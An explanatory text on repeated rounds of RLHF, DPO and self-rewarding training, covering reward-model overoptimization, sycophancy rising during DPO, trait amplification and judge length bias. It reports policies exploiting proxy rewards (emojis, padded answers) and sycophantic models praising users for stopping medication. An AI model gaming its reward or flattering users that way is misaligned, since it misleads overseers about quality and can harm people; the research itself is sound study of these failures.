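Nie and colleagues brought the reward model back into reinforcement learning for the character model they built on Llama 3.1. One reward model scored single answers and supplied the training signal. For evaluation, the team added a second that compared two answers side by side. Both started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and were trained on the same comparisons, so they probably shared many errors. The team also ran live experiments, which didn't depend on the reward models. For a week, randomly chosen users talked to the new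 version while others kept the current one, and Meta measured how regularly people used it (breadth) and how much its users engaged (depth).

According to the reward model, version 12 beat its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But among users, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Warning signs had included a reward-model win rate of only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers and a sharp rise in the share of answers with emojis. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable.

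The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between user and internal prompts, as a sign of overfitting. The next three versions stayed below 65% and engagement recovered. One failure and three successes are weak evidence for that exact number, especially since the team also changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce emojis. Engagement is also an imperfect measure, because people can keep talking to a character without being better off for it. Models that predicted whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up also helped select training data, so user behaviour was not entirely independent of training.

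The Allen Institute for AI used other judges in place of a learned reward model for much of Olmo 3's training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that relies largely on checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In 15 of the 16 benchmarks in the paper's main results, a program can check the answers or whether instructions were followed. The other benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, uses an AI judge.

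The DPO pairs have no such check. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the pairs were made without anyone comparing the answers. The preferred answer came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a version with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model would usually write the better answer. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred answer from a pool written by 23 open models.

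The Allen Institute released the data and the checkpoints from every stage, so outside researchers could look for problems that its own evaluations had missed. They found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with users who are wrong) more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the later reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Training only on the pairs built by model size produced more sycophancy than training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, so a fixed rule can introduce a systematic error just as a reward model can.

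## Controlled experiments on repeated rounds of training

Anthropic and Meta changed many things at once as they retrained their reward models, so it is hard to tell which parts of the cycle helped. Smaller experiments can change one part at a time.

Gao and colleagues had already used their reinforcement learning formula to predict what repeated rounds should do. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, each stage earns $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right)$, and together they earn

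$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Splitting the training into k rounds therefore adds βd ln k to the gold score. With the illustrative coefficients from before (α = 0.55 and β = 0.20), a single round peaks at 1.15, and four rounds over the same distance would reach 2.75. Each extra round helps less, with the second adding 0.80 and the fourth 0.33. Extra rounds don't change the α term, so they don't reduce the random errors that slow progress from the start. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and left testing its assumptions to future work.

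### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues tried repeated rounds with small open models. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. All the prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions. Each round had six steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
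2. The gold model picked the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers decided which comparisons to use, from this round and earlier ones.
4. A new proxy learned from those comparisons, always starting from the same pretrained model.
5. The researchers decided whether to use the new proxy alone or combine it with earlier ones.
6. They chose a starting point for the new policy, and PPO trained it for 6,000 steps on other instructions.

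Steps 3, 5 and 6 each involve a design choice, and the experiment compared these options:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | The newest 1,000; all of them so far (4,000 by round four); or 1,000 sampled equally from every round |
| Reward | The newest proxy's score; the average of all the proxies' scores; the lowest of their scores; or the score from one proxy made by averaging their weights |
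| Starting policy | The SFT model; the previous round's trained policy; or a point in between |

The in-between option starts each round from a mix of two models' weights, (1 − η) times the previous round's starting point plus η times the policy that round produced. Setting η to 1 means continuing from the latest policy, and setting it to 0 would mean restarting from the SFT model every round.

Every 300 PPO steps, the researchers had both the proxy and the gold model score answers to 2,000 instructions that neither the policy nor the proxy had trained on. They ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one that they had the resources to run only four times. A single four-round run took about 35 hours on one GPU, plus 18 hours for the gold model's scoring, so eight seeds used nearly 18 days of GPU time, which helps explain why the models are so small.

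The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001. Even at a KL divergence of 200 nats, it reduced the reward by just 0.02 points, so it did little to keep PPO from training well past the best checkpoint. This setup is useful for studying overoptimization, but a team that stopped each round early would start the next one with a less overoptimized policy.

### More comparisons, and newer ones

When training pushed first-round policies past about 200 nats, their gold scores fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model still had positive gold scores at those distances, regardless of which comparisons their reward models were trained on. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and already did best in the second round.

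Some of the improvement came from having comparisons of the policy's new answers. A reward model that learns only from the newest 1,000 comparisons has no more data in round four than in round one, yet its policy held up much better. The amount of data also mattered, since the full pool beat both the newest 1,000 comparisons and a sample of 1,000 from across the rounds. That sample did only slightly better than the newest 1,000. Wolf and colleagues also tried a sample in which each instruction appeared exactly once. It helped a little at medium distances, so repeated instructions were not the main weakness of sampling.

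Pooling old and new comparisons may have helped much more here than it would help a big developer that already has a million. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Wolf and colleagues went from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000, which may be the range where extra data helps most, although their models and training settings differed from those of Gao and colleagues.

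The study also lacks a comparison with a single round of 4,000 labels, all on the SFT model's answers, so it can't show that four small rounds work better than one large round with the same number of labels. Anthropic's equal-size experiment is better evidence on that point because it held the number of comparisons fixed.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also found that the policy did better with a mix of two kinds of data than with either kind alone. One kind had labels from the original reward model, and the other compared answers from the updated policy with answers from the previous one.

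Pooling old comparisons is safer than pooling old answers, which is what Meta did to restore Llama 2's ability to rhyme. This is because Meta's reward models had selected those answers, whereas in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model had chosen the preferred answer in each old comparison.

### Combining old and new reward models

Pooling increases the time needed to train each reward model as the number of rounds grows. With 70-million-parameter proxies, neither averaging the finished reward models' scores nor averaging their weights did much better than using the newest proxy alone, though either method might have retained information from earlier rounds with less training time. The likely reason is that the older proxies were never trained on the later policies' answers, so their scores for those answers were unreliable.

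With 160-million-parameter proxies, every method improved, and averaging the scores and taking the lowest score improved the most. By the fourth round, both nearly matched pooling the data. Suppose the home-repair team's first proxy gives numbered steps a one-point bonus and its second gives none. Averaging their scores leaves half a point for the policy to exploit, while taking the lower score leaves none if the proxies otherwise agree.

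These methods shift computation to PPO, which in round four has to run four reward models on every answer instead of one. Averaging the weights avoids this because it produces a single model. Since the small proxies performed about equally well under all the methods, Wolf and colleagues recommend choosing between them by how much computation they require.

### Where the next policy starts

Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the SFT model improved every round with comparisons sampled the same way, so the difference was due to the starting point.

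Wolf and colleagues attribute the problem to a loss of variety. PPO can only learn from differences between the answers it samples. If the home-repair policy already numbers everything, a better reward model has no plain answers to reward. An overoptimized policy can therefore be a bad starting point for further training, but it is still useful for collecting comparisons, because the labeller can see from its bad answers what the last reward model got wrong.

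Mixing the weights gave results between those of the other two methods. The policies improved steadily on average, but mixing couldn't recover the seeds that had overoptimized most, and it didn't catch up with restarting. It did considerably better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues think it might match or overtake restarting after more rounds, but they ran only four.

This is a problem for the prediction from Gao and colleagues, because its distances add up only if each round continues from the last, and continuing was the option that failed. Their formula assumes that the policy returns to the start of the curve whenever it gets a new reward model, but a policy whose outputs have lost their variety can't benefit from one. Pooling breaks another of their assumptions, but in the policy's favour, because a reward model trained on more data should have better values of α and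 β.

### Outside labels in every round

The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed each round with pooled comparisons and a restart every round. For most methods, the gains shrank after about three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every combination the researchers tried.

Average scores can hide disagreements between the proxy and the gold model about the few highest-scoring answers, which are the ones PPO trains the policy to produce. Wolf and colleagues therefore put both models' scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions match. In every round, it began rising again once the policy had moved past the kind of answers in the latest comparisons, and it rose fastest in the first round. The statistic is best read alongside the gold scores because it doesn't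 compare scores answer by answer, so a proxy could have the right distribution of scores and still rank the answers wrongly.

The gold model supplied 1,000 new choices in every round, and the proxies did not affect how it made them. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a team repeatedly brings in new outside judgements. Its good results are weak evidence that training would go as well if the team used its old reward model for labelling instead.

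Repeated retraining may not converge, even with outside labels. Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of a "performatively stable" model, which here means a reward model that stays the same when retrained on answers from a policy optimized against it. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a model, but only if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in its next round of training data. PPO can turn a small change in rewards into a very different policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

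Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, go further and argue that retraining can reinforce a reward model's errors. They treat each round as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then adjusts to the answers the policy writes. PPO ignores that adjustment and treats the current reward model as fixed. If training took it into account, the policy would maximize a different reward:

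$$\tilde{r}(x, y) = r(x, y) + \bar{g} \cdot I(x, y)$$

Here r is the reward model's current score for answer y to prompt x. I describes how retraining would shift the reward model's parameters if that answer became slightly more common, and $\bar{g}$ describes how such a shift would change the policy's average score. The extra term is the current answer's effect on later rewards. If the reward model overrates an answer, retraining on it will usually lower the scores of similar answers. The extra term is then negative and reduces the incentive to produce that answer, whereas PPO without the term optimizes directly toward overrated answers.

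Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure "alignment collapse". In their experiments with small networks, it was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. For example, a reward model that can only give numbered steps one fixed value cannot learn that they help with installing a dishwasher but not with changing a light bulb, however many comparisons it is trained on. To counter the collapse, the researchers add an estimate of the missing term to the policy's training as a penalty. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this produced better-aligned answers than standard iterated RLHF.

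These findings conflict less with those of Wolf and colleagues than they first appear to. In the theory, the reward model learns only from the current policy's answers, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by also keeping the old comparisons. Larger reward models also did better in their experiment, as one would expect if limited capacity is part of the problem. When policies restarted from the SFT model, even reward models trained only on the newest comparisons led to better results than in round one, so collapse isn't inevitable.

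New labels help less when the preference data favours a bias. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that five rounds of retraining reduced the growth of such a bias but also made answers somewhat worse.

### Traits passed from one model to the next

Wolf and colleagues studied what happens when someone keeps correcting the reward model. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran an experiment with no reward model, reported in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave a model a trait, trained another model on its answers, and repeated this for several cycles to see whether the trait grew stronger. Without a reward model, the experiment isolates the effect of training on a model's own answers.

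The researchers used seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone they called "bliss". To create the first model in each series, they trained an ordinary model on a small set of examples that showed the trait strongly. They then compared three kinds of training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, each new model learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to questions about work, health and personal dilemmas.
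- In document training, it learned to imitate free-form text that its predecessor had written, as a small-scale imitation of pretraining on web pages full of AI-generated text.
- In DPO, it learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model, which didn't have the trait.

In the first two, each new model normally started from the original model, so only the data carried the trait forward. For DPO, the researchers compared restarting from the original model with continuing from the latest checkpoint.

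GPT-4o-mini graded each model's answers to 12 questions, giving one score from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait and another for coherence. The researchers averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by probability, which makes the result less variable than a single score. They counted a series as amplified if any model from the fourth cycle onwards scored at least 15 points above the first model with the trait. Because this rule uses the highest of several noisy scores, if anything it should overcount amplification.

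| Training | Starting point in each cycle | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Original model | Usually held steady or faded |
| Document training | Original model | Grew in 12 of 270 series |
| Document training | Latest checkpoint | Did not grow |
| DPO | Latest checkpoint | Often grew, depending on the trait |
| DPO | Original model | Mostly did not grow |

### Why imitation rarely amplified anything

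Training a model to imitate its predecessor's answers doesn't reward it for going beyond them, so it copies the trait at about the same strength or loses some of it. With 250 or 1,000 new answers per cycle, the bliss trait stayed at about the same level. In another test, it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

The exceptions often disappeared when the setup changed slightly or the runs were repeated. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create the first model and 30 or 40 answers in each later cycle. With 26 examples, it had nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. The researchers also repeated some of the supervised runs that had shown amplification. This was a sensible check against the winner's curse, since they had picked those runs for their high scores. When they kept the same first model but made new random draws in the later cycles, the trait grew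 in 43 of 170 attempts, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, it grew in 1 of 170.

The last figure probably makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. Small changes had a large effect on whether the first model acquired it. For hopelessness, going from 14 examples to 16 took the first model from just over the 5% threshold to over the 40% threshold.

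When traits did grow under imitation, the models usually deteriorated too. One superstitiously optimistic model ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis. Sycophancy was a worrying exception, as some models stayed fluent while praising people for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

### Why continual DPO could amplify a trait

DPO works differently because each pair includes a rejected answer, so the model moves away from the original model's answers as well as towards its predecessor's. If training then continues from the new checkpoint, the next round pushes the model further in the same direction.

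As a simplified example, suppose the home-repair team's original model numbers the steps in 10% of its answers (odds of 1 to 9), and each cycle of DPO triples the odds. If each cycle continues from the last checkpoint, the share rises to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%. If each cycle restarts from the original model, the share is 25% after every cycle. A model that only imitates the 25% model will also number the steps in about 25% of its answers.

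In the experiment, continual DPO greatly strengthened the bliss trait, moderately increased misanthropy and hardly affected misalignment. Superstitious optimism grew or held steady under most settings. Each cycle used only 40 to 160 preference pairs. Amplification still occurred when a more recent model wrote the losing answers, as long as the winning answers came from a model with slightly more of the trait.

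Neither DPO nor continued training was enough by itself to amplify traits. Continuing from the latest checkpoint didn't amplify traits in document training, and it barely changed the pattern for hopelessness in supervised fine-tuning. DPO with restarts mostly didn't amplify traits. The one partial exception used a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per cycle, but the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

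A fixed rule made the newer model's answer the winner in these DPO pairs, as a stand-in for users who consistently prefer the latest version. Nobody judged the answers themselves, and Olmo 3's pairs built by model size had a similar weakness. A reward model that always favours a trait might have a similar effect, since every round would push the model in the same direction. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate for such a trait, because users may keep choosing the more agreeable answer. They advise that developers who continually update a model should track undesirable traits that raters like.

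The changes under continual DPO are also harder to detect. GPT-4o-mini's coherence scores stayed fairly high while the traits grew. In one representative run, the average sentence had drastically fewer characters by the fourth cycle, but the scores largely failed to reflect this. The researchers also measured how many plausible next words the models had to choose from. For superstitious optimism, this number rose along with the trait in most runs, so the models weren't just repeating one answer. It fell sharply only in the three runs where coherence collapsed.

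The experiment used extreme examples to create the traits, only model-generated text in every later cycle, and tiny datasets. The researchers chose these harsh conditions because milder ones had produced no amplification, according to their LessWrong summary, *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*. That makes the negative results fairly reassuring. It is less clear how quickly continual DPO would strengthen a trait in a real product, where human-written data and other training goals would work against it.

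### What restarting can and cannot undo

Restarting helped in both experiments, but it solved a different problem in each. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, it discarded a policy that an early reward model had damaged, while the comparisons collected from that policy were kept and used to train the next reward model. In Roe and colleagues' experiment, restarting prevented the pushes from adding up, but an existing trait could persist because it was still present in the data.

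Restarting the policy therefore does not remove errors in the data or the reward model. If the home-repair team restarts its policy every round but keeps a reward model that gives numbered steps a one-point bonus, each new policy will learn to number its steps again, though the problem might not get worse from one round to the next.

Restarting means that each new policy has to relearn everything the last one learned from reinforcement learning or DPO. Wolf and colleagues note that this limits how much a policy can gain from continued training. In their summary, the Chicago researchers describe restarting as the cleanest defence they have evidence for, but "likely unrealistic", because it would stop developers from making cumulative improvements to a model.

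That seems too pessimistic for some pipelines. Anthropic restarted its policy every week, and Meta restarted each version of Llama 2-Chat from the base model. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* restarts both the policy and the reward model each round, and uses the trained versions only to produce better data for the next. Progress can still accumulate this way, but only if the data preserves it. Llama 2-Chat, for example, got worse at rhyming when its data failed to preserve that skill. As a developer's post-training becomes longer and more varied, a restart puts more progress at risk and the training becomes more expensive to repeat.

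Developers can also restart after only some rounds. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another before a restart. Mixing the weights, as Wolf and colleagues did, keeps part of each round's progress, but it works best if developers stop each round before the policy overoptimizes.

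## Self-rewarding models: when the judge is the model being trained

Wolf and colleagues used a gold model to label new pairs in every round, so the judgements came from outside the loop. A year earlier, in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had tried training without an outside labeller. One model wrote answers, graded them and trained on the results, and the trained model graded the answers in the next round. They hoped the judge would improve along with the policy, which a frozen reward model can't do.

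Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, use "self-improvement" for any automated loop of this kind, including loops with a separate reward model or verifier. Self-rewarding is a stricter case, because the same weights do the writing and the grading. A round goes like this:

1. A language model writes new prompts after seeing a few examples.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
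3. The same model grades each answer out of five, three times over, and the grades are averaged.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades become a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

In the main experiments a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the prompts, although the trained model can do that job too.

Human preferences entered the training before the first round. Yuan and colleagues started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They added 1,630 examples of judging, written by a model and kept only if they ranked the answers as people had.

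People also wrote the grading instructions, which offer a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before any training in judging, the model using these instructions agreed with people on the order of 65.1% of answer pairs. It agreed on only 26.6% when given a different five-point scale, presumably because it often gave both answers the same grade.

### What improved, and who measured it

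The first model, M1, was trained on the seed data alone. M1 graded the 3,964 pairs used to train M2, and M2 graded the 6,942 pairs used to train M3.

| Model | Wins and losses against the previous model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | – | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 55.5% to 11.7% | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
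| M3 | 47.7% to 12.5% | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

GPT-4 was the judge for both sets of win rates. The authors also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and saw the same progress. A third model, Claude 2, chose the checkpoint to keep in each round. The model's own grades were therefore used for training, but not for selecting checkpoints or measuring the reported results. Many pipelines with a separate reward model don't keep training, selection and evaluation as distinct.

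The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. Its agreement with people rose from 65.1% to 78.7% when the model trained on judging examples filtered using human rankings. The two self-graded rounds then added only three points. The test set probably contained some 500 pairs, which gives a standard error of nearly two points, so each round's gain could be noise. The test pairs also consisted of human-written answers, whereas in training the model grades its own.

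Win rates rose in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Between M1 and M3, scores fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of school science questions and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a test of factual recall.

### The no-new-information objection

The main objection to self-rewarding comes from information theory. Let H stand for what people prefer, $M_t$ for the model at the start of a round and $M_{t+1}$ for the model at the end. The model writes and grades its training pairs without consulting anyone, so those pairs can depend on H only through $M_t$. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives

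$$I(H; M_{t+1}) \le I(H; M_t)$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. However many rounds follow, the model can't come to contain more information about people's preferences than it had at the start.

The experiment by Yuan and colleagues wasn't quite closed in this sense, because Claude 2, an outside model, chose the checkpoints. But choosing among a few checkpoints adds only a few bits of outside information.

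Supporters of self-training accept the theorem, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) reply in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model may have knowledge it has trouble using. Recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. Training can teach the model to write the answers it already recognizes as good. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that computation can make existing information more accessible, while new information has to come from observation, experiment or independent checking.

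A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a model gets a question right with probability p. It writes two answers, and when exactly one is right, it picks the right one with probability a. If it then learns to imitate its picks, its new chance of being right is

$$p' = p + p(1-p)(2a - 1)$$

If the model starts at 40% accuracy (p) and can tell right answers from wrong ones 70% of the time (a), its accuracy rises to 50% after one round and 60% after two. This gain requires no outside information because it comes from the model's existing ability to tell right from wrong. If a is 50%, accuracy stays at 40%. If a is 30% because the model has a misconception about the topic, accuracy falls to 30% after one round and 22% after two.

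The reply therefore depends on the judge being better than chance, and researchers have tested when models meet a similar condition. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) says a model has a positive "generation-verification gap" when it picks a correct answer from several attempts more often than a single attempt is correct. On three of its test sets, taking the most common answer was enough to produce a positive gap. Huang and colleagues had each model generate 50 answers and selected the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often did better than the usual method of choosing the most likely next word at each step.

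The gap isn't guaranteed, however. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that it widens with a larger judge and narrows with a larger writer, whose mistakes are harder to detect. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews one earlier study that found no gap for a Qwen model on factual questions, and another that found tasks where models write better than they judge.

Most of this evidence concerns questions with a correct answer. It doesn't show whether a model is as good at recognizing what people would prefer, and training gives the model many chances to learn a consistent mistake.

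### A liking for long answers, over two rounds

The formula applies equally well to features unrelated to quality. Suppose the home-repair team has its model grade its own answers. The model writes some short answers and some padded ones that are twice as long, and users find both kinds equally helpful. At first, 40% of the answers are long. When the model compares a long answer with a short one, it picks the long one 70% of the time.

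In round one, 16% of pairs contain two long answers and 48% contain one of each. The chosen answer is long in 49.6% of cases (16% + 0.7 × 48%), so the model learns to write long answers about half the time. In round two, the same calculation gives 59.6%.

These figures are the same as for the model that was learning to be right, and the model's own grades rise in both cases, so nothing inside the loop distinguishes this case from real progress. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% preference corresponds to a bonus of 0.85 points, so after two rounds the average grade is 0.17 points higher with no benefit to users.

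The drift may also speed up. If training on its own choices strengthens the model's preference for length to 80%, the second round ends at 65% instead of 60%. DPO can also shift the model faster than imitation does, as when it amplified traits in the experiments by Roe and colleagues.

Answers in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues more than doubled in length, which the researchers acknowledge may have helped the win rates, since judges tend to rate longer answers higher. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three self-rewarding rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Between the first and third rounds, its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,916 to 2,871 characters. But its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference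 for long answers, fell from 26.7% to 24.0%.

A judge can also favor shorter answers. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), AI judges chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs they agreed on, close to the 70% in the example. After DPO on 240 pairs, the model's typical answer was 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. Balancing the average length of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset didn't help. The researchers caught the problem before any human evaluation because they had set an acceptable length range in advance.

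### Does a model prefer its own work?

Researchers have also worried that a model will favour its own answers regardless of quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines this self-preference bias as how often a judge favours its own answers, minus how often those answers are better. The subtraction matters because a good model should often prefer its own answers.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured self-preference bias in 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three were close to neutral.

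When a model chooses only among its own answers, a general bias toward its own writing does little harm because every candidate gets the same bonus. The bias does more harm when the model overrates some of its habits more than others. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) had models write between 1 and 32 answers, grade them and keep the best. The more candidates there were, the more the model overrated the one it kept. This is another case of the winner's curse, and in self-rewarding training the overrated answer also becomes training data for the next judge.

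### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model to write better answers and relies on its judging ability improving as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains that ability directly. After writing and grading answers, the model acts as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own gradings of the same answer and choosing which is more accurate. DPO then trains the model on both its preferences between answers and its preferences between gradings.

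The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on the judging examples from Yuan and colleagues. They then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to every prompt and graded each one 11 times. For each prompt, they trained the judge using the answer whose grades varied most.

The researchers also stopped the model from always choosing the answer with the top grade. Suppose the grades for a prompt run from 3 to 5. With the setting used in the last round, the preferred answer was the shortest of those graded 4.2 or higher, and the rejected answer was the longest of those graded 3.8 or lower. This rule adds outside information, because the researchers already knew that AI judges overrate length and corrected for it by hand.

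They compared this method with ordinary self-rewarding, which also had length control. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the human rankings came from Open Assistant.

| Round | Self-rewarding: length-controlled win rate | Meta-rewarding: length-controlled win rate | Self-rewarding: agreement with people | Meta-rewarding: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
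| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Answers improved in every round and barely got longer, so length bias doesn't explain the gains. But the judge finished about where it had started. Its agreement with people peaked in round two, and the researchers suspect it fell afterward because the model's answers had become less like human-written ones. This fits the reply to the information objection, that a judge of roughly constant quality can keep improving a policy for several rounds, better than it fits the hope that the judge itself will keep improving.

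It's less clear how much the meta-judge contributed. Training used it only in the first two rounds, but the gap between the methods was largest in the fourth, when their length settings also differed. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

The meta-judge quickly developed biases of its own. It chose the grading with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices raised the judge's average grade from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. When both gradings gave the same score, the meta-judge also came to favour the one presented first.

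An outside judge can give worse results, though. When the researchers had Starling, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, choose the answer pairs instead, the first-round win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for self-judgement. They suspect that Starling has a length bias of its own.

### The third round

A DPO-trained model can also judge answers without grading instructions. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward formula from the derivation of DPO, which scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it. The method, called DICE, subtracts a length penalty, tuned so that chosen and rejected answers are about equally long on average, and mixes in pairs from the original preference dataset.

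Their comparison method had the same models grade answers according to written instructions, as Yuan and colleagues did. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round | Zephyr 7B: DICE | Zephyr 7B: written grading | Llama 3 8B: DICE | Llama 3 8B: written grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.7% | 12.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 15.4% | 25.1% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 14.1% | 27.6% | 21.8% |
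| 3 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 20.6% | 16.9% |

DICE lost most of its gains in the third round with both models. Chen and colleagues point out that their models had already been trained with DPO once, so their second round corresponds to Yuan and colleagues' third model. Yuan and colleagues may have ended their experiment just before a decline would have shown.

Chen and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is their use of the same prompts in every round. The meta-rewarding experiment used a new sample of prompts each round, and its model was still improving in round four. This fits their explanation, but the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

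The DICE reward may also become less reliable in later rounds. In round one, it measures what the model learned from the original preference data, but in round two it measures what changed during round one, when many of the labels were already the model's own. Each round therefore rewards the model for moving further in the direction it has just moved. The reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of a sample of first-round pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data, but this comparison doesn't cover later rounds.

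*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) offers another explanation for why progress stops. As a model improves, its best and worst answers become more alike, so DPO has less to learn from the difference. That would explain a plateau, but a decline in performance needs an additional cause, such as labels that have become wrong.

The decline can also come later. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds in which a small Qwen model wrote its own mathematics questions and treated its most common answer as correct. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked in round four and had begun to decline by round nine. The variety of the model's answers, its confidence and the spread of its rewards all fluctuated, but did not clearly predict the decline.

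### Two judges in one model

If a model contains both a judge that follows written instructions and one derived from DPO, perhaps each can be used to check the other. Zhou and colleagues compared the two during self-rewarding training and found that they disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round. That is roughly the rate expected from two weak judges, since independent judges that were each right 60% of the time would disagree on 48% of pairs. On RewardBench, the instructed judge was right about 50% of the time with one Mistral model, which is no better than guessing, and about 60% with another.

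Zhou and colleagues then trained the two judges to agree, and used only the pairs they agreed on for DPO. Over three rounds, the weaker model's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with 15.9% when a strong outside reward model chose the pairs. The judges' shared verdicts were also more accurate on RewardBench than either judge's alone.

Agreement helps because it filters out mistakes that only one judge makes. If two judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right on 69% of the pairs where they agree. But these judges share all their weights, so they are likely to make many of the same errors, and training them to agree could increase that overlap. Zhou and colleagues seem to have known that the judges shared a length bias, since they subtracted a length penalty from the scores instead of relying on agreement to remove it. *On-Policy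 Self-Training* (2026) states that its own method, which checks answers for consistency, has the same limitation, because errors that a model makes consistently still get into its training data.

### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the successes. It studies a simplified loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already assigns to it, rather than a written grade. Huang and colleagues had also analysed this reward.

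With this reward, the ideal DPO-style update makes the new probability of each answer proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. A model that starts by giving three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% will give the first one 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three.

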